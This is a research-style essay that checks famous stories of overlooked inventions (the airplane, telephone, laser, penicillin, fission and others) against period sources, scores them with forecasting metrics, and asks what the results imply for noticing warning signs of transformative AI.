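# How often transformative technologies went unrecognized at introduction, and what that implies for AI warning signs

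## What counts as recognizing a technology early?

Historians and economists who study early recognition look at how well people judged inventions when they first appeared, before anyone could know which would matter. Popular accounts dwell on the failures, such as the telegraph company that turned down the telephone or the head of IBM who saw no large market for computers. Some economic historians have concluded from cases like these that contemporaries usually cannot tell which inventions will matter. Nobody seems to have checked that conclusion against a complete list of important technologies, so any figure for how often people overlooked them is an estimate based on investments, patents, sales records and old forecasts.

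Many people who build or study AI expect it to change society about as much as electricity or the industrial revolution did. If contemporaries usually overlooked technologies that important, governments and the public should not count on noticing when such AI appears, and there is a case for preparing before the evidence looks convincing. Waiting for clearer evidence is easier to defend if contemporaries usually noticed.

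### From invention to impact

A technology can be dated from its invention, introduction, diffusion or impact. Invention is when someone first gets the technology to work, often in private. Introduction is the first public demonstration, publication or sale of a working version. Diffusion is the technology's spread among people, firms or countries, and impact is the change in output, health or daily life that follows.

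Slow adoption alone is weak evidence that people failed to recognize a technology's importance. Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction in 1831, and dynamos, which use it to generate current, came into use in the early 1880s. Yet only 25 percent of American factories used electric power in 1910, according to *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) by the Stanford economic historian Nathan Rosenberg. By 1930 the figure was 75 percent, and gains in measured productivity began to show only in the 1920s. Rosenberg attributes the delay partly to serviceable plants that had years of life left. A factory owner who kept his steam engine in 1900 may have understood perfectly well what electricity could do.

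A technology counts as recognized if a named group of observers said it would matter greatly, or acted as if it would, within a stated number of years after its introduction. The verdict can depend on the number of years chosen. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, Hoover Institution, 2026) dates the discovery of penicillin to 1928 and its widespread medical use to the 1940s. Counting from 1928, penicillin looks neglected if the limit is five years but not if it is twenty.

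### Four ways to miss a technology

Rosenberg complains that writers on innovation focus on a single uncertainty, "Will it work?", and overlook several others. The term "unrecognized" also hides distinctions, because it covers at least four kinds of mistake.

Observers can make four kinds of mistake about a new technology. They may not believe that it works or can be made to work, which was the view a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences took of gas turbines for aircraft in 1940. They may accept that it works but fail to see that it will matter, like the mainframe manufacturers who dismissed the personal computer as a "hacker's toy". They may not foresee how people will use it. Companies designed small quadcopter drones for photography and hobbyists, and soldiers in Ukraine used them to spot for artillery and carry grenades. Finally, they may misjudge how soon it will arrive.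 American intelligence knew what an atomic bomb was and expected the Soviet Union to build one, but Langan Riekhof and Lin note that the first Soviet test, in August 1949, came years ahead of the estimates.

People who study military surprise have arrived at similar lists. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), written for the US Army, uses a Defense Intelligence Agency scheme with four types of surprise: a scientific breakthrough, the unveiling of an adversary's secret work, progress faster than expected, and a new use for existing equipment. Langan Riekhof and Lin's categories cover a technology's emergence, timing, new applications, diffusion, and effects that surface much later. Both schemes include timing and use, which is some reassurance that these distinctions are real. The military list mainly adds secrecy. People can't be blamed for misjudging a technology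 they have never heard of, and by the definition above, a secret technology has not yet been introduced.

Some mistakes count more against an observer than others. Someone who expects the wrong use may still see that the invention is important. Marconi, for example, thought radio would serve ships and newspapers rather than mass audiences, but he still considered it important. An error about timing can be harmless or as bad as disbelief, depending on how long preparation takes. An official who expects a technology in fifty years and gets it in five will probably have done no more to prepare than a colleague who thought it impossible.

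Whether a technology was recognized early also depends on whom you ask, because policymakers and technical experts can give opposite answers. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that could compete with leading American ones. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that this shocked the US policy community but not most AI researchers, who could follow Chinese progress in publications and patents. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes former OpenAI board member Helen Toner describing a similar split over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of task. She told Congress in 2024 that policy circles often take talk of AGI for a pipe dream or "a marketing ploy," while the scientists and engineers at the big companies pursue it in earnest.

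Four mistakes and four groups of observers make sixteen combinations, and each leaves a different sort of trace.

| Mistake | Specialists | Firms and investors | Press and public | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubting that it works | Expert reports that call it impossible or impractical | Refusals to buy or license on technical grounds | Coverage that treats it as a hoax or a fantasy | Grant rejections on technical grounds |
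| Not seeing that it will matter | Few follow-up papers or citations | Patents turned down, little money for development | Brief notices, little interest in surveys | No program, inquiry or legislation |
| Not seeing its main use | Research aimed at a side problem | Products for a minor market | Stories that mention only a minor use | Rules and purchases suited to an older technology |
| Not seeing how soon | Forecasts with dates far too late | Investment that comes after rivals have moved | Polls that put it decades away | Plans that start after the effects arrive |

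Some of these traces are easier to interpret than others. A rejected patent offer has a date and a price, but a lack of newspaper coverage might mean that the editor found the invention dull or never heard of it. The groups also overlap. Engineers inside a company are specialists with a financial stake, so an outsider might dismiss their enthusiasm as marketing.

Specialists also deserve more trust on some rows of the table than on others. They know most about whether a device works. Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over whether AGI will transform society depends much less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history, including how technologies usually develop and what span of time a prediction should cover. They want a broader definition of an expert. If they are right, agreement among AI researchers is good evidence on the first row and weaker evidence on the rows below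 it.

### Misses and false alarms

Judging how well people recognize technologies early requires counting both misses and false alarms. The miss rate is the share of technologies that turned out to be important but that observers did not recognize early. A false alarm is a technology that observers hailed as transformative but that did not become so within the period they forecast. In a reply to Rosenberg's 1996 paper, the economic historian Joel Mokyr gave the example of space travel, which people trying to imagine the 1990s half a century earlier had expected to be common by then.

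Weather forecasters have the same problem with rare events, and they have worked out the arithmetic. Every forecast of a yes-or-no event ends as a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct silence. UCAR (2018), an American consortium for atmospheric research, teaches these measures:

- miss rate = misses ÷ (hits + misses)
- false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms)
- false alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences)

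The false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate have similar names but can give very different numbers. Suppose that 1,000 inventions appear in some period and 20 of them go on to change the world. An observer hails 40 inventions as transformative and is right about 15. She missed 5 of the 20, a miss rate of 25 percent. Of her 40 alarms, 25 were false, so her false alarm ratio is 62.5 percent. Her false alarm rate is only about 2.6 percent, because those 25 were among 980 inventions that came to little. The ratio is more practical for the history of technology, because historians can list the inventions that people hailed, but hardly anyone kept a list of those that were rightly ignored.

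The same example shows why a miss rate means little without a count of false alarms. An observer who hails all 1,000 inventions has a miss rate of zero, but their judgments are useless. The Developmental Testbed Center's *High-Resolution Hurricane Test* warns that forecasters can catch more of the real events just by saying "yes" more often. Overall accuracy doesn't help either. The observer in the example was right about 970 of the 1,000 inventions, but someone who never hailed any would have been right about 980. The Center's *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts* recounts a real case from 1884, when the American forecaster John Finley reported that his tornado predictions were 96.6 percent accurate. His peers pointed out that predicting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2 percent.

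The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm a miss would do. CAWCR, an Australian weather research center, gives the example of airport fog, a rare event that forecasters may reasonably over-predict because failing to predict it is so expensive. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, apply that reasoning to AI and would rather monitor some developments that come to nothing than overlook one with large effects. They concede that a wrong list of things to watch could waste money and draw attention away from something more important. Their argument supports a low threshold for monitoring, but gives much weaker support for a low threshold for costly action, where each false alarm does more harm.

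### Transformative AI and warning signs

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed one, partly to help decide whether such AI has arrived. The detailed definition covers three cases. The first is AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that drives such a transition. The second is AI that could do the work behind most full-time jobs as they stood in 2016, or behind more than half of world wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people. The third is AI-centered technology, such as surveillance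 or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition directly.

This is a very high bar, and readers tend to assume a lower one. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history and found that the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

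Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, divide transformative AI into three levels. AI might permanently change a single domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare, change most of life, as electricity did, or change society as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Only the last level meets Karnofsky's definition. They also find no consensus that any single technology has ever caused change on that level; clusters of technologies seem to have done so. This limits what we can learn from the history of inventions, since the individual inventions whose reception historians can study mostly had effects comparable to electricity's or smaller. A wider definition is more useful for comparing AI with the past, one that counts AI as transformative if its effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial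 revolution or of electricity.

A warning sign is an observable event or measurement that should raise an observer's estimate that transformative or dangerous AI is near. A sign can be present even if nobody heeds it. Cremer and Whittlestone call such signs "canaries" and propose that experts find them by listing the milestones on the way to some outcome, drawing arrows from each milestone to those it would make easier, and picking out the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or that all progress must pass through. They tried this for human-level AI, using limitations that 25 experts had named in interviews, and their candidates included flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new settings. However, Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves and offer the result only as an illustration.

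In 22 of the interview transcripts behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants discuss what would change their minds. Coding ability came up eight times, often in terms of how long a task AI can complete alone. How much AI speeds up researchers' own work came up three times, and one participant suggested watching for a tenfold gain. Two participants pointed to companies keeping their best models to themselves for a competitive edge, though this would also remove much of the evidence outsiders would need.

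Even visible signs may not prompt anybody to act. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions against treating indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response, and recommends using them to structure continuing assessment. That flexibility lets people explain away each sign as it comes, a worry close to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that there will be no fire alarm for AGI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also raise the possibility that AI could jump to radical effects without a smaller transformation first to serve as a warning.

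### The claim to test

Rosenberg stated the pessimistic view of recognition in its strongest form. He wrote in the introduction to *Exploring the Black Box* (1994), as quoted by DBx on the blog Cafe Hayek, that history shows it to be "remarkably difficult to appreciate the potential significance of an invention" when it is first introduced. He told a conference the same year that the future had been "obviously not obvious" to contemporaries of most major twentieth-century inventions, according to the Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*. Since he said this of most such inventions, his remark implies a miss rate above one half.

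It is less clear what exactly people missed. Significance belongs on the second row of the table, but the failures Rosenberg lists are usually failures to foresee an invention's uses or the size of its market. People could see an invention as important from the first day and still be surprised by its uses. If that was the usual pattern, history gives little reason to expect transformative AI to pass unnoticed, but plenty to expect wrong ideas about what it will do. If contemporaries usually failed to see that the inventions mattered at all, the outlook for warning signs is much worse.

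Rosenberg called his evidence "anecdotal" but said he had deliberately chosen anecdotes that covered many of the century's most important innovations. Luc Soete, another economist at the 1996 meeting, was inclined to agree with him but first wanted a fuller account of which technologies count as "major", and asked "at what time, though, and on what basis?"

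## Which famous stories of overlooked inventions hold up?

Writers on innovation repeat the same few stories about people who failed to see what was coming, and Rosenberg relies on most of them. The stories cover the airplane, the telephone, radio, the computer, the transistor, the laser, penicillin and nuclear fission. Letters, newspapers and share prices from the time support some of them and contradict others, and usually the real mistake was different from the one in the story.

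### The airplane, 1903 to 1908

Wilbur and Orville Wright first flew a powered airplane at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on December 17, 1903. *When You Change the World and No One Notices*, a popular account from the investment firm Collaborative Fund, says that hardly anyone paid attention for years and that the *New York Times* first mentioned the brothers in 1906, in passing.

Other newspapers were quicker. The *Dayton Evening Herald*, in the brothers' home town, ran the headline "DAYTON BOYS FLY AIRSHIP" on its front page the next day, according to the Springfield News-Sun. GenealogyBank's *On This Day a Dream Came True the Wright Brothers Flew* reproduces an Associated Press report from the front page of the *Kansas City Star*. According to the report, the machine flew three miles at a height of sixty feet, but the longest flight that day covered 852 feet at a height of about ten feet.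 Many editors thought little of the news. The *St. Paul Globe* put three paragraphs at the bottom of page four, according to the Library of Congress's *The Wright Brothers History Takes Wing at the Library* (2023).

Magazines followed within weeks, and Wright Brothers History's *Collecting Wright Brother First Flight Magazines* (2025) quotes many of them. *Scientific American* published an inaccurate account on December 26, *Harper's Weekly* on January 2. *Collier's* called the flight "the most notable achievement in flying-machine experiments" on January 23. The December issue of the French journal *L'Aérophile* warned that the newspaper reports might be exaggerated, but also repeated a French army captain's plea to French aviators not to waste a minute. On December 30 the engineer Octave Chanute, a friend of the brothers, told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that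 they seemed to have succeeded. Specialists had therefore heard of the flight within two weeks, and a few understood its importance.

The press's real failure came later, when the brothers spent 1904 and 1905 flying over a cow pasture eight miles from Dayton. They completed a full circle in September 1904, and on October 5, 1905, Wilbur flew 24 miles in 38 minutes. Dayton's newspapers printed almost nothing. Fred Kelly, in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, asked the editors why. "We just didn't believe it," said Dan Kumler, a former city editor who remembered trolley passengers coming in to ask why his paper ignored the flights. Luther Beard, managing editor of a rival paper, often rode the trolley with the brothers and felt sorry for them. The Wrights had invited reporters to watch in 1904, and a dozen or so came, but the engine misfired and the machine went only about sixty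 feet. One or two reporters came back the next day, and none came after that.

Kelly, the brothers' authorized biographer, argues that journalists, to cover their own embarrassment, made up the story that the Wrights were secretive. Historians at East Carolina University write that the brothers deliberately avoided the press in those years for fear of giving away how they controlled the machine. Wilbur's letters suggest that both are partly right. He had invited reporters in 1904, but in December 1905 he told Chanute that he hoped to sell the invention "as a strict secret" and wanted to keep quiet about all negotiations with governments. Kelly also exaggerates when he calls A. I. Root, a dealer in beekeeping supplies, the first magazine editor to recognize that people could fly. Root's article appeared in March 1904, weeks after articles in *Harper's Weekly* and *Collier's*. Root still deserves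 credit for going to Dayton, seeing the first circular flight, and offering *Scientific American* an eyewitness account, which its editor did not use.

In January 1906 Scientific American was still writing of the Wrights' "fabled performances". The item, which the magazine reprinted in *50, 100 & 150 Years Ago* (2006), reasoned that American reporters would surely have found out about experiments so important. The editors found the lack of press coverage suspicious because they considered flight a subject in which "almost everybody feels the most profound interest". They then sent questions to seventeen witnesses whom the brothers had named, which anyone could have done earlier to settle the matter, and got eleven replies. By April, in *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906), they were presenting the flights as real.

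The US Army's record is worse. In January 1905 its Board of Ordnance and Fortification turned down the Wright brothers, saying that a flying machine had to reach practical operation "without expense to the United States" before the board would consider it (text at Dayton History Books). In a June 1905 letter to Octave Chanute, Wilbur called the reply "a flat turndown". The Wrights had offered finished machines at a contract price, but the board seems to have mistaken them for two more inventors seeking a grant. The War Department had already spent $50,000 on Samuel Langley's airplane, which crashed in 1903.

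The British showed more interest and sent Lieutenant Colonel John Capper to Dayton in October 1904, where he invited the Wrights to submit a proposal. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Military Airplane* (2004), talks with Britain, France and Germany then stalled because no government would pay $100,000 or more for an airplane it had not seen fly, and the brothers would not show it without a signed contract. The brothers did not fly in 1906 or 1907. The US Army advertised for an airplane in December 1907. On August 8, 1908, Wilbur flew two circuits of a racecourse at Le Mans, and the French experts who had doubted him immediately dropped their doubts.

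The popular story is therefore right that the world took until 1908 to accept the airplane, but wrong that nobody had heard of it. People had heard of it but did not believe it, and hardly anyone claimed that a working flying machine would be unimportant. The delay was four years and eight months counting from Kitty Hawk, but less than three years counting from the long flights of 1905, when the Wrights first had an airplane that could turn and stay up.

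### The telephone and the memo

American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* describes William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, as the man who made the worst decision in American business history. The story goes that in late 1876 he refused to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000. Many versions quote an internal memo that calls Bell's plan "idiotic on the face of it".

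The memo in which Western Union rejected the telephone is a fabrication. Wondermark's *True Stuff*, which draws on research by Phil Lapsley, traces it to a 1968 engineering journal. Richard Levine published it there after combining two versions that Boston-area engineers had been circulating. Its supposed recipient, Chauncey Depew, was a railroad lawyer who joined Western Union's board only in 1881. Collaborative Fund still quotes a similar reply as genuine.

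The offer to Western Union probably happened, but its date and price are uncertain. The reported price comes from Bell's assistant Thomas Watson, who told the story more than 35 years later. In *Constructing an Industrial Divide*, David Hochfelder (2002) found letters by Gardiner Hubbard, Bell's main backer, that suggest talks with Western Union between October 1876 and December 1877. Western Union's letterbooks contain no sign of talks before February 1878.

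It is also unclear how much Orton would have been buying. Hubbard himself wrote in January 1878 that he doubted anyone could make a valuable instrument under the 1876 patents, and that the useful features were in the 1877 patents. His engineering assessment was fair, but he was badly wrong about the law, because the claim that later gave Bell control of the industry, on sending sounds by "electrical undulations", was in the 1876 patent.

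Orton did call the telephone a toy, if Depew's memory is reliable. Hubbard had offered Depew a sixth of the business for $10,000, and Depew asked Orton for advice. By Depew's account, published in 1924, Orton also told him that Western Union owned an earlier patent by Elisha Gray and would take the business away from Bell if the device proved to have any value. Western Union did invest in new technology, spending about $1 million on telegraph and telephone patents while Orton ran it. Within about a year it was selling its own telephones, designed by Thomas Edison, and Bell had to sue. In July 1879 Orton's successor was still demanding the larger share of any joint company.

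Western Union left the telephone business later that year in exchange for Bell's promise to keep out of telegraphy. Rosenberg treats this as shortsightedness. Western Union did badly underestimate the telephone, but it had also lost confidence in its patent position and faced a more urgent threat in telegraphy, its main business. The financier Jay Gould had set up a rival telegraph company that May, and Hochfelder found letters showing that Gould's managers and Bell's both saw the value of an alliance.

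Goldfarb and Kirsch report in *Bubbles and Crashes* that in mid-1879 Bell's company could get only $50 for shares with a face value of $100. Within months of the settlement in which its competitor withdrew, it sold the last 500 for $600 each. That twelvefold rise suggests outside investors already saw some value in telephones and had worried mostly about whether Bell would be the one to profit. But the market was tiny, with only 338 shareholders, twelve of whom held more than half the shares, and Goldfarb and Kirsch can't say for certain which of several worries had kept the price down.

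Bell described the telephone network fairly well within two years of his 1876 patent. In March 1878 he wrote to British investors about a system of wires that would connect houses, shops and factories through a central office, much as pipes carried gas and water. Rosenberg also thinks Bell missed the point of his own invention, because he titled the patent as an improvement in telegraphy, but a patent title is weak evidence of what an inventor expects.

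### Right about the importance, wrong about the use

In Rosenberg's electronic examples, unlike with the airplane, people generally accepted that the device worked, and many thought it important, but they were wrong about what it would be used for.

Guglielmo Marconi wanted to sell wireless to people who needed to send private messages where no cable could go, and the Royal Navy ordered his sets in 1900, about four years after his first public demonstrations in London. Engineers still thought of wireless this way after they learned to transmit speech. J. J. Carty, chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company, said in 1915 that wireless telephones would mainly reach places where nobody could string wires. Rosenberg tells of a future leader of the broadcasting industry who could think of only one regular use for broadcasting, Sunday sermons. David Sarnoff, later head of the Radio Corporation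 of America (RCA), was among the few who imagined music and news in every home. Regular broadcasting began around 1920, and investors soon became enthusiastic. By Goldfarb and Kirsch's figures, an RCA share rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932.

Thomas Watson Sr., the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for maybe five computers. The remark is famous, but nobody has produced a speech, letter or report from the time that contains it. A likely source is his son, Thomas Watson Jr., who told IBM's shareholders in 1953 that salesmen for the company's first commercial scientific computer had expected five orders from a sales trip and came back with eighteen.

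Rosenberg does not use the quotation, claiming only that Watson Sr. rejected the idea of a large market around 1949 and that most people before 1950 thought a few machines would meet world demand. He partly defends their view. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than a hundred feet long and contained 18,000 vacuum tubes, any of which could fail, so a forecast of low demand for that machine was sound.

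Not everyone dismissed the computer. The *New York Times* put ENIAC on its front page in February 1946. By the end of 1951 the US Census Bureau had a commercial computer, and J. Lyons, a British catering company, was using a computer for office work. Howard Aiken of Harvard, who knew more about computers than almost anybody, was much slower to see their use in business. In 1956 he said that if a machine built for differential equations also turned out to suit department-store billing, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered".

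The story that the transistor, the small solid device that replaced the vacuum tube, was overlooked holds up only in part. Researchers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's laboratory, first got it to work in December 1947. They kept it secret for about six months and demonstrated it to the press on June 30, 1948. The *New York Times* buried the news at the end of its radio column the next day, but the item described transistors working in a radio, a telephone system and a television set. Rosenberg's account is wrong to date the public announcement to December 1947 and to say that the column suggested only better hearing aids.

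The low placement of the transistor story shows that a newspaper editor misjudged the news, but it is weak evidence of what engineers thought. They had been looking for a replacement for the vacuum tube. Bell was licensing the transistor to other manufacturers by 1952, and the inventors shared a Nobel Prize in 1956.

The story that Bell overlooked the laser comes from an excellent source, Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for the underlying work. He wrote in 1968 that Bell's patent department at first refused to patent his and Arthur Schawlow's idea because light waves had never mattered to communications. Rosenberg relies heavily on this story. But the department had refused only a proposal on paper, and Bell's lawyers changed their minds and applied in July 1958, almost two years before Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in May 1960. The US military was already interested,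 and in 1959 it gave a small company called TRG about a million dollars to build a laser. When Maiman's laser was announced, newspapers wrote about death rays.

People did have trouble finding uses for the laser at first, and one of Maiman's assistants joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. But surgeons used the laser on a patient's eye within eighteen months of its invention, according to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa 2022), a set of generalizations from Korzekwa's work at the research group AI Impacts. Lasers took much longer to carry telephone traffic, for reasons that had little to do with the laser itself.

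### Penicillin and fission

Penicillin is the pessimists' strongest example. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold was killing bacteria in one of his dishes, and published the finding in 1929. The paper's title presented the mold's juice as a way to isolate a particular bacterium in the laboratory. Fleming thought it might also work on wounds. According to Korzekwa, he later insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections, and scepticism and misunderstanding about its properties delayed penicillin by about ten years.

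Chemists in London tried to purify penicillin in the early 1930s but gave up because it kept breaking down. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain at Oxford took it up again at the end of the decade and showed in 1940 that it cured infected mice. Their first patient improved but then died because they could not make enough of the drug. Recognition was fast after that, and by 1944 American factories were supplying the Allied armies.

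Penicillin was not a secret in the 1930s, and people were dying of infections it would have cured. Nobody had a usable drug until 1940, which helps excuse the doctors' neglect of penicillin but was also a result of it. One small group failed to make a usable drug in 1932, and another group succeeded within about two years of serious work.

Nuclear fission usually appears in these lists because of two physicists. Ernest Rutherford said in 1933 that anyone who expected power from splitting atoms was talking moonshine. Fission was not discovered until five years later, so he did not overlook an existing technology. Enrico Fermi's case is closer to a real example. As the story is now told, he declared in 1939 that he was 90 percent sure a chain reaction in uranium was impossible.

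The story about Enrico Fermi comes from a recollection by his fellow physicist Leo Szilard, published in 1968, after both men had died. Early in 1939, just after news of fission reached America, Szilard wanted physicists to take the possibility of a bomb seriously. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, and when Rabi asked how remote, he said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it.

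Fermi's estimate of ten percent was reasonable, because nobody had yet measured how many neutrons each fission releases, the number on which a chain reaction depends. He still took the possibility seriously. He and others at Columbia University soon began measuring that number and had encouraging results by March 1939. Albert Einstein signed a letter of warning to President Roosevelt in August, and by the end of the year both the German and the American governments had uranium committees. Fermi ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942.

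Contemporaries saw that fission could matter greatly, and few discoveries have won attention so fast. The American committee started with only a few thousand dollars, though, so officials who accepted the possibility may still have thought it distant.

### Recognized at once, or kept secret

Lists of overlooked inventions leave out the ones that people recognized immediately, because those don't make amusing stories. Wilhelm Röntgen sent colleagues his first report on X-rays at the start of January 1896. Newspapers reported the discovery within the week, and doctors were using X-rays to examine fractures before winter ended. Doctors in Toronto first gave insulin to a diabetic patient in January 1922. Eli Lilly was manufacturing the drug within the year, and the work won a Nobel Prize in 1923. On April 12, 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had worked in a trial involving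 more than a million children, and the US government licensed it the same day.

In all three cases, people already wanted what the invention did, and one demonstration was enough to show that it worked. Anyone could see the bones in an X-ray photograph of a hand. People wanted what penicillin offered just as much, but Fleming had nothing he could give a patient. The Wrights' flights were as clear a demonstration as an X-ray picture, but for three years very few people saw them.

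Some technologies came as a surprise because they were kept secret, not because people failed to see their importance. Most of the world learned about the atomic bomb on August 6, 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima, but thousands of scientists and officials had been working on it for years. In the early 1970s James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The agency kept their work secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford, who didn't know of the British work, published the idea in 1976, and their first readers quickly recognized the idea's importance.

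A historian who dated public-key cryptography from Ellis's secret work at GCHQ would wrongly conclude that the public had neglected it for years. GCHQ has less of an excuse, because it had the idea first, thought it impractical on the computers of the time and did little with it. Secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing a technology, and so from suggesting uses for it.

### Why people misjudged

Rosenberg's explanation for this is that getting an invention to work settles only one of several uncertainties. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had written as if the first successful introduction of a product removed most of the doubt and left only the easy work of imitation. Rosenberg thinks new questions begin at that point, and he prefers to call many of them "ignorance" rather than "uncertainty". People can assign odds when they know the range of possible outcomes, but in 1960 nobody could have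 listed the uses lasers would have.

Part of the trouble is that first versions are poor, which Korzekwa lists as the first of four patterns in the history of major advances. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a couple of sentences and failed after three weeks. Korzekwa suggests that builders who want to be first focus on making the thing work at all and neglect what would make it useful. His main exception is the atomic bomb, because the Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon and solved the practical problems before its first test.

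Korzekwa's second pattern is that improvement then tends to be quick. By his figures, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for fifteen years after the invention of the laser. An accurate description of a new machine can be badly wrong five years later. Korzekwa offers computer hardware as a counterexample, because its progress stayed smooth through several changes of technology.

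An invention may also have little use until another is developed. The laser was no use to the telephone system without glass fiber that could carry light for long distances, and in the early 1960s the only fiber available was far too crude. To see the laser's value to the telephone company, Bell's lawyers would have had to foresee both better fiber and its combination with the laser. Rosenberg mentions an excellent book on the telecommunications industry, published as late as 1981, that did not discuss fiber. The best transatlantic cable in 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, while the first fiber cable, in 1988, could carry 40,000. The usefulness of computers similarly depended on transistors. A later invention can also make an earlier one less promising, as fiber did to communications satellites in the 1980s.

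Inventors usually start with a narrow problem, and people then associate the invention with that problem. British inventors developed the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and for a long time people thought of it as a pump. In the 1830s and 1840s, Americans saw railroads as feeders for canals, to be built where the ground was too steep for a canal. Rosenberg thinks this is almost unavoidable, because a new technology often belongs to a system that does not yet exist, so people compare it with the old system. He also argues that a technology must meet a need at a price people will pay. People both underestimate and overestimate that market. RCA and Ampex pioneered the video recorder for television stations but gave up before they had a product for the home, and Sony and Matsushita took the market. The Concorde flew very well but lost British and French taxpayers billions of dollars.

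Korzekwa also found that specialists were usually still arguing about which methods would work until somebody succeeded. The engineers of the first transatlantic cable disagreed about how signals travel down a long wire. Few of the people racing to build a laser expected Maiman's design to work. Manhattan Project scientists made widely different guesses about the size of the first explosion, and some expected no explosion at all. Korzekwa adds that these specialists mostly agreed on the outlines of the problem and knew what they did not know.

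If experts always disagree before a breakthrough, and also disagree about many things that never work, then their disagreement gives outsiders little evidence about whether a breakthrough is close. Korzekwa draws the same conclusion for AI, where he expects researchers to dispute whether the most important capabilities are feasible until somebody demonstrates them.

His remaining pattern is more encouraging because it would give observers something to watch for. He writes that big advances tend to follow a period of faster progress by lesser-known methods. For example, intense flash lamps came before the laser, and better conventional explosives shortly before the atomic bomb. He finds this pattern less convincing than that of rapid improvement after an advance, and he admits that it may only reflect the general acceleration of technology between 1700 and 2000.

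Korzekwa estimates a roughly 50 percent chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong. If the patterns were independent and equally likely to hold, that would mean about 84 percent confidence in each, which is respectable for a historical claim but a weak basis for planning. He did not analyze counterexamples statistically. His cases also came mostly from a crowd-sourced search for sudden jumps in progress, which favored technologies with an obvious measure of performance. Rosenberg's evidence has a similar weakness, since Soete suspected that historians take most interest in inventions that surprised people.

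Most of these corrections leave Rosenberg's practical advice intact. He wants governments to support many lines of research and avoid committing early to a single large project, as he thinks the United States did with nuclear power. Much the same advice would follow if people usually saw an invention's importance but mistook its use.

### Scoring the cases

In the table below, a group counts as having recognized an invention if its leading members did so within five years of its introduction. A dash means the evidence is too thin to judge.

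The five-year limit matters a good deal. The flights at Le Mans came only four months before the airplane's five years ran out, so a four-year limit would make the airplane a miss for the press and for governments. Penicillin is the only one of the eight famous cases that every group missed. With radio, the computer and the laser, people were mainly wrong about how the technology would be used. The eight cases are not a random sample, so one in eight is not an estimate of the miss rate.

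| Technology (introduction) | Specialists | Firms and investors | Press and public | Governments | Main mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane (1903) | Divided until 1908 | Recognized in 1908 | Reported at once, disbelieved until 1908 | US Army refused in 1905, sought bids in December 1907 | Doubting that it worked |
| Telephone (1876) | Recognized | Western Union competed by 1878; investors wary until late 1879 | — | — | Underrating the market and Bell's patents |
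| Radio (1896) | Recognized | Recognized, for private messages | — | Royal Navy bought sets in 1900 | Not seeing its main use |
| Computer (1946) | Recognized, for science | Divided | Front-page news | US Census Bureau had one in 1951 | Not seeing its main use |
| Transistor (1948) | Recognized | Recognized | Brief notice | — | Press did not see that it would matter |
| Laser (1960) | Recognized | Recognized, after Bell's early doubts | Excited about weapons | US military paid for research in advance | Not seeing its main use |
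| Penicillin (1929) | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Doubting that it could become a drug |
| Nuclear fission (1939) | Recognized within weeks | — | Reported within months | Committees within a year | Not seeing how soon |
| X-rays (1896), insulin (1922), polio vaccine (1955) | Recognized | Recognized | Recognized | Recognized, for the vaccine | None of importance |
| Atomic bomb (1945) | Insiders knew beforehand | — | Recognized once public | Builders knew beforehand | Secrecy, not misjudgment |
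| Public-key cryptography (1976) | Recognized once public | — | — | GCHQ had it first and did little | GCHQ thought it impractical |

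## Do long adoption lags show that a technology was overlooked?

Adoption lags are more systematic evidence than the corrected stories, and they could suggest that those stories are too kind to past observers. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Countries may have been slow to start using technologies like the telephone and the car because people did not see their value.

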